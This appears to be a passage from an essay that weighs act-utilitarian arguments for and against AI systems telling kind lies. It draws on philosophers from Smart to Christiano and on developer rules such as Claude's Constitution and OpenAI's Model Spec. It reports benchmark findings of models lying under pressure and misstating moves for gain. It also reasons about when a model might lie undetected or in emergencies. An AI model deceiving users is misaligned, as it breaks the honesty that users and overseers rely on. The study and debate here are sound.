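Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured how often models lie under pressure. They put each model in a situation with a reason to say something false, such as writing a press statement for a company with something to hide. They then asked it about the same fact neutrally, several times, to establish what it believed. They counted the statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief. Across the models they list, the rate of lying ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

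The researchers also worked out how much each model valued honesty, from its choices between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models that valued honesty more lied less, with a moderate correlation. This result measures what models prefer, not whether they can foresee the effects of a lie, so it doesn't show that the decision can be left to a model with good values. A model that values honesty highly could refuse every lie, including those that would do good. Knowledge alone did not make models honest either, since those trained with more computing power knew more facts but tended to lie more often.

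In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty had a downside. In one, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's analysis, and the employee will lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000 by correcting the mistake. The models recommended honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer immediately. They recommended it more often when they reasoned first, and generally more often the longer they reasoned, from one sentence up to 64. The amount of reasoning made hardly any difference for Gemini 3 Flash.

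The evidence suggests that the models did not choose honesty because they had thought about the consequences and found that lying was a mistake. Yuan and colleagues gave another model the reasoning without the final decision and had it guess the recommendation. It was right about 97% of the time when the recommendation was honest, but only 53% when it was deceptive, barely better than chance. Rewording the dilemma or adding random noise to the model's internal activity also overturned deceptive recommendations much more easily than honest ones. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to drift back to a stable, honest default.

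The dilemmas could not test how well AI systems predict the effects of a lie. They varied the downsides of honesty but left out its benefits and the long-term results of deception. The managers and colleagues in them were fictional, so forecasts could not be checked against real reactions.

Models that reason better are not always more honest. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, had 18 models play simple games in which they could tell the other player which move they had chosen. All of them misstated their move in at least some conditions, generally more often when they could gain from it, and models that reasoned better tended to do it more. The instructions listed the payoffs, so the models could see exactly what a successful lie would gain, whereas a chatbot deciding what to tell a user has no such list.

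## Whether to calculate each time or follow a rule of honesty

An act-utilitarian who cannot predict the effects of a lie can adopt a rule of honesty instead of estimating B, p and the other terms for each new story. Act-utilitarianism allows this as a rule of thumb, which the speaker follows only because it usually gives the best results.

A rule-utilitarian might follow the same rule of honesty as an act-utilitarian, and they would disagree only about the cases where following it turns out badly. Suppose a critic's honesty makes a writer give up, when false praise would have led to a long career without harming anyone. If the best rule forbids such lies, a rule-utilitarian holds that the critic acted rightly, while an act-utilitarian holds that the critic acted wrongly. The act-utilitarian may add that honesty was still the rational choice, because the critic had no evidence that this writer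 was an exception.

### Habit, haste and bias

In his half of Smart and Williams, Smart recommends rules mainly to people who are short of time. A man who sees a stranger drowning can't stop to consider whether the stranger is a dangerous criminal, or whether the rescue will give a timid onlooker a heart attack. He knows that saving a drowning person is almost always right, so he jumps in. Other decisions are too small to be worth calculating. Smart thinks people would go mad if they worked out the consequences of every trivial promise, and that a husband who offers to wash the dishes because his wife looks tired does better not to calculate first.

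Smart's other reason for following a rule is bias. He imagines a man choosing between two jobs who has informally promised to take the lower-paid one. The man may underestimate the loss of confidence that breaking his promise would cause, and overestimate the good he could do in the better-paid job. If he suspects this, he may come closer to what an unbiased act-utilitarian would advise by trusting the accepted rule than by calculating.

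Lack of time is a weak reason for an AI system to follow rules, because a model can write pages of reasoning before it answers, and a company can spend months deciding how its model should treat beginners' stories. Bias is a better reason, because training on users' approval can distort a chatbot's estimates much as the higher salary distorts the man's.

Smart also pointed out that people do not deliberate when they act from habit. An act-utilitarian can therefore ask only whether to strengthen the habit or break it, and doing either can be a deliberate act. Training a model to be honest is such an act. An act-utilitarian company can compare the results of this training with those of training the model to tell kind lies, and can choose honesty without claiming that every honest answer will be the best one.

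### Moore's stronger claim

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore accepted that in some cases breaking a generally useful rule must have better results than keeping it. But he argued that nobody should ever break such a rule, because "we can never know which those cases are". He thought that a person who believes he has found an exception is probably mistaken, partly because he usually wants the result that the exception would allow. Even if he is correct, his example will encourage other people to break the rule when they should keep it.

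Moore limited this advice to rules that are both generally useful and generally practised. In other cases, he told people to judge the likely results directly. Most people do not practise a rule against all lying, since they make exceptions for compliments and unwelcome presents. Moore's argument therefore supports the rule they do follow, against lying for gain or to escape blame, more than it supports a rule against falsely telling a beginner that her story is excellent.

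Smart replied that Moore exaggerated both the usefulness of rules and people's tendency to unconscious bias. Moore recommended the rule only as the best way to get good results, so Smart did not accuse him of rule worship, but he thought the argument from probability was faulty in detail. One fault is that Moore compares how likely the rule and the person are to be correct, but ignores how much good or harm is at stake. A lie with a 30% chance of saving a life may be worth telling even if it will probably just embarrass somebody.

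A rule of never lying can also be too strict when the stakes are small. Suppose a speaker considers a kind lie in 1,000 conversations. In 50 of them the lie would do 1 unit of good, and in the other 950 it would do 2 units of harm. A speaker who classifies 90% of each kind correctly will tell 45 good lies and 95 bad ones, for a net of 45 − 190 = −145. Never lying gives 0, so this speaker should follow Moore's advice and never lie. At 99% accuracy, the net is about 49.5 − 19 = 30.5, so the speaker does better without the rule. The speaker breaks even at about 97.4% accuracy. Speakers also have to know how accurate they are, because one who is right 90% of the time but believes the figure is 99% will give up the rule and do harm.

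### Criterion and decision procedure

A criterion of rightness is a standard for what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is the method a speaker uses to choose. Sidgwick drew this distinction in a passage that Smart quotes, saying that people need not consciously aim at the end that supplies the "criterion of rightness". R. Eugene Bales later used it to defend the theory in *Act-Utilitarianism* (1971). Critics had objected that nobody can work out all the consequences of an act in time. Bales replied that this would make act-utilitarianism a poor decision procedure, but the theory could still correctly describe what makes acts right. In the same way, "the route that takes least time" correctly defines the fastest route, though a driver can't work out from it where to turn.

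Peter Railton described an agent who uses this distinction in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). The "sophisticated consequentialist" wants to live a life that has the best results and decides in whatever way achieves that, which may mean hardly thinking about results at all. He compared such people to a tennis player who wins more matches once he stops thinking about winning and starts caring about the game itself. Railton accepted that a person with the best dispositions will sometimes act wrongly because of them, and that changing them to prevent this would do more harm than good.

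Smart did not go as far, because he offered act-utilitarianism as a method for deciding whenever people do deliberate. The difference matters for an AI system that reasons before it answers. A model that treats honesty as a rule of thumb can ask in every conversation whether this one is an exception. If it has learned that lies are bad because people find out about them, it has a reason to lie whenever it predicts that nobody will find out. An act-utilitarian company may therefore get better results from a model that values honesty for its own sake than from one that shares the company's theory.

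### Archangels and proles

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare thought that people should think critically about morality when they have time and information, and rely on firm principles when they do not. He described two extreme characters. The "archangel" has superhuman knowledge, superhuman powers of thought and no human weaknesses, so he can work out the effects of every option in a new situation and needs no rules. The "prole", named after the masses in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, cannot think critically about morality at all and has to get firm principles from other people by education or imitation. Hare thought that everyone resembles both characters to some degree.

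An AI system comes closest to the archangel on B. It was trained on far more fiction than most critics have read, and current models forecast average reactions fairly well. But an archangel would also know which of two beginners was about to leave her job, while the system may have only her story and one question to go on. The system is further from the archangel on S, because models predict people's actions less well than their feelings.

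The system might have good statistics for the part of p that concerns private discovery, if a company collected them. In estimating the risk of public exposure, it is much more like the prole, because nobody can test whether it recognizes a risk of one in a million. Researchers could measure how far trust falls after a single kind lie, and the system could learn that part of L. But no experiment has shown how the public would react to news of several million kind lies. C depends on what other copies of the system are saying and how magazines are coping, and the system can't learn either from a single conversation.

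The company is in a better position than the model to do the work of Hare's archangel. It can run trials, count its model's lies and take its time, and then give the model a principle to follow in each conversation. However, unlike the archangel, a company that earns money from returning users has its own interest in the answer.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

An act-utilitarian counts all the consequences of an act, including those that come centuries later. Smart thought people could usually ignore these remote effects because they "approximate rapidly to zero like the furthermost ripples on a pond". His exception was Adam and Eve deciding to have a child. If they have endless happy descendants, the effects never shrink, but the couple can still choose rationally if they have reason to expect later generations to be happy. An ordinary couple does not decide whether the human race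 continues, and Smart supposed that if they have no remote descendants, other people will have more. He needed remote effects to fade when nobody knows whether they will be good or bad, and he admitted that he did not know how to prove that they do.

James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that many of an act's effects do not fade over time. In his example, a bandit in what is now southern Germany spares a pregnant woman around 100 BC, and one of her descendants is Hitler. Killing people and having children change who will exist later. Much smaller acts can do so too, by altering when two people meet or conceive a child, and each new person affects who is born afterwards. The foreseeable effects are then a tiny part of the total, and Lenman thought they gave a consequentialist very little reason to prefer one act to another.

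A kind lie to the writer has unforeseeable effects of this sort. She may stay up late celebrating, and her story will slightly change the working day of twenty editors. But honest criticism would change her evening too, and nobody can know which of the two would benefit people living in 2300 more.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguished unknown effects that cancel from those that do not. In "simple" cases, a person has no reason to think an effect more likely to follow from one act than from the other. Helping an old woman across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might leaving her at the kerb. Greaves argued that a person can treat such possibilities as equally probable, so that they cancel out in expected value. In "complex" cases, a person has some reasons to expect large effects in one direction, others to expect them in the opposite direction, and no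 clear way to weigh them. Her example is giving money for malaria bed nets, which save lives but may also change the size of the population, and it is hard to say whether that would be good or bad in the long run.

The effects of the writer's late night are a simple case, so Smart's rational agent can ignore them even if they never die away. A company's policy on flattery is more like the bed nets, because no symmetry guarantees that its effects cancel out. If the company's model never flatters, people may rely on it more, which could leave them better informed or less able to judge a story for themselves. If it sometimes flatters and people learn to doubt it, they may miss good advice, or they may stay usefully independent of machines.

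The objection applies to honest answers and silence as well as to lies, because all three have unforeseeable effects. It also weakens the act-utilitarian case for a rule of honesty, since the evidence that honesty usually works best covers months or years at most. Smart pointed out that W. D. Ross, who rejected utilitarianism, would face the same difficulty, because Ross counted doing good as one duty among others. Anyone who argues for honesty from ignorance of the future would have to show that false beliefs tend to have worse remote effects than true ones. Perhaps they do, because people with true beliefs can correct their mistakes as they go, but that argument relies on knowledge about beliefs rather than ignorance of the future.

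### The rules that developers publish

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It generally favours good judgement over strict rules, but leaves much less room for judgement about lying. Claude should "basically never directly lie", and should not tell even a white lie such as claiming to love a gift. Honesty is not one of the document's absolute limits, or "hard constraints", but Askell and colleagues want it to work much like one.

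Some of Askell and colleagues' reasons are consequentialist. They say Claude talks to so many people that it is in "an unusually repeated game", where a lie that seems ethical in one conversation can badly damage trust in later ones. In game theory, players in a repeated game meet again and can respond to what happened before. Here the other player is in effect the whole public, so this is the same argument made earlier about L. They also expect AI systems to become more capable and influential, and think people will need to trust what AI tells them, both for safety and to keep public debate healthy.

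Their other reasons would apply even to a lie that did no harm. They call honesty a core part of human ethics, and they want Claude to respect people's right to reach conclusions by their own reasoning. They define deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that a person has not consented to, and would not consent to if she understood what was happening. The writer who objected that her critic had decided for her could use this definition to state her complaint. An act-utilitarian can take her lack of consent as evidence of harm, since people tend to refuse lies that would harm them.

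Askell and colleagues think that teaching a model even a narrow behaviour can change its wider character. A model trained always to recommend professional help, for instance, might learn that it is the kind of entity that protects itself before it helps anyone. If they are right, an act-utilitarian should also consider that training a model to flatter beginners could make it more likely to deceive people about medicine or money, and the harm would soon exceed the 1 unit that each writer gains.

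The *Model Spec* (October 2025), OpenAI's rules for its models, says that by default a model should not mislead anyone, either by making false statements or by withholding information that would materially change a person's understanding. It specifically rules out white lies. In its example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. The model should say that it can't predict this and offer to talk about rebuilding trust, rather than reply that it is sure she will. A user who wants a critique should get constructive feedback, not "a sponge that doles out praise".

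However, OpenAI let developers and users explicitly instruct a model to override its default against lying, so a developer could have a bot say that it was not sure which model it ran on. OpenAI also ranked the options for a model with confidential instructions, from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and revealing the confidential information. The model could therefore lie to protect a secret, although by default it could not lie to comfort a grieving person.

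An act-utilitarian might object to allowing lies that protect a company's secrets while forbidding lies that comfort people, since comfort is often worth more than a secret. Sidgwick's example of the secret ballot suggests a defence. OpenAI can announce that its model may deny having confidential instructions, and the denials will still protect those instructions, because a questioner who doubts a denial learns nothing from it. But false praise would lose much of its value if OpenAI announced that the model might give it.

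OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. One is honesty and transparency, which means the model should be truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). It should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). OpenAI admitted that its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

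Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old. He quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency "by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may consider what a user would think on reflection, but should not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. A critic who lies because he expects the writer to thank him in ten years treats his prediction as the writer's decision. This objection concerns who should decide, so it would apply even if his prediction were correct. By contrast, OpenAI's complaint in the 2025 version that flattery "erodes trust" is consequentialist.

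### Acting as if everyone knew

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a procedure that still compares consequences but rules out most secret lies. In *Integrity for Consequentialists* (2016), he says that when he considers an option, he pretends that picking it causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who picks it. When he considers breaking a promise, he therefore counts what would have been lost if the other person had known he would break it in those circumstances. That loss is usually large, because he made the promise in order to be believed.

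False praise for the weak story fails this test, because praise from a speaker known to flatter everyone is less useful to the writer than tactful criticism. The speaker can reach this result without estimating p. The man who lies about his vote in a secret ballot passes the test, because he loses nothing if everyone knows he would lie to anyone who asked. Christiano's procedure therefore allows Sidgwick's better rules but excludes most of his personal exceptions.

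A strict act-utilitarian will object that the pretence that everyone knows about the lie is often false. If a lie to a dying man will stay secret, a speaker who imagines it is public counts harm that will not occur. The procedure is good only if people who use it get better results than people who estimate the risk of exposure directly. That seems more likely for a deployed model than for a private person, because the public can learn whether a model is willing to lie without catching any particular lie.

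### What a rule without exceptions costs

In the short-story example, following a strict rule of honesty loses at most 1 unit per conversation, since tactful criticism already provides 3 of the 4 units. Askell and colleagues discuss a sadder case, in which someone's pet has died of a preventable illness that nobody caught in time and the owner asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were to the owner at the time, and that their grief reflects how much they cared. Those statements may give the owner most of the comfort that a lie would.

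Tact does not always work this well. If the owner asks whether the animal would have lived had they gone to the vet on Monday, and the answer is yes, a refusal to say may give it away. Claude can't placate the owner with a vague answer or create a false impression through selective emphasis, because Askell and colleagues count both as breaches of honesty. For the dying man whose estranged son has not asked about him, hardly any true statement would be as welcome as being told that his son had asked. Anyone who defends a strict rule of honesty on act-utilitarian grounds has to accept losses like these.

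An AI that follows a rule of honesty gives up the good that some lies would do, and an exception for lies that users ask for recovers little of it. Askell and colleagues say that Claude does not break its honesty rule if a user asks it to play a role or even to lie to them. But a writer who has asked for praise knows that Claude is praising her because she asked, so the praise is less likely to encourage her.

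Emergencies are a better reason for making an exception. Suppose an AI system answers a woman's messages, and a violent man asks it whether she is at her sister's house. She is, and he will take a refusal as a yes. Most people who disapprove of white lies would still want the system to tell him she isn't. An emergency clause would let it lie whenever it believed a life was at risk.

Because real emergencies are rare, a rule of honesty with an exception for them can lead to many mistaken lies. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is an emergency, and the system recognizes 99% of emergencies but also mistakes 0.1% of other conversations for them. In 10 million conversations, it will tell about 99 lies in real emergencies and 10,000 when there is no emergency. The exception can still be worth having. If each of the 99 lies does 1,000 units of good and each of the 10,000 does 5 units of harm,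 the net gain is 99,000 − 50,000 = 49,000 units.

This result depends on people not changing their behaviour once they know about the clause. Anyone who wants the system to deceive someone has a reason to invent an emergency, and another 10,000 false alarms would turn the gain into a loss of about 1,000 units. Askell and colleagues say that clear rules work better than judgement when mistakes are very harmful, when individual judgement may be unreliable, or when people have this kind of incentive to manipulate a model. One public scandal of the size assumed earlier would also lose 1 million units, about twenty times the original gain.

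A rule of refusing to answer can sometimes replace the lie. In one of OpenAI's examples from 2025, a user asks whether the model's confidential instructions contain a particular word, and the model declines to answer. The refusal reveals nothing because the model would decline whether or not the word was there. The system that answers the woman's messages could likewise refuse every question about where she is, whoever asks and wherever she is. Her friends would find the system less useful, but the violent man would learn nothing from a refusal, even if the company published the rule.

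Such a rule has to be in place before the man asks. In an emergency nobody prepared for, strict honesty could lead to someone's death, and a clause allowing the lie would depend on the system's judgement of a kind of situation it had rarely or never met.
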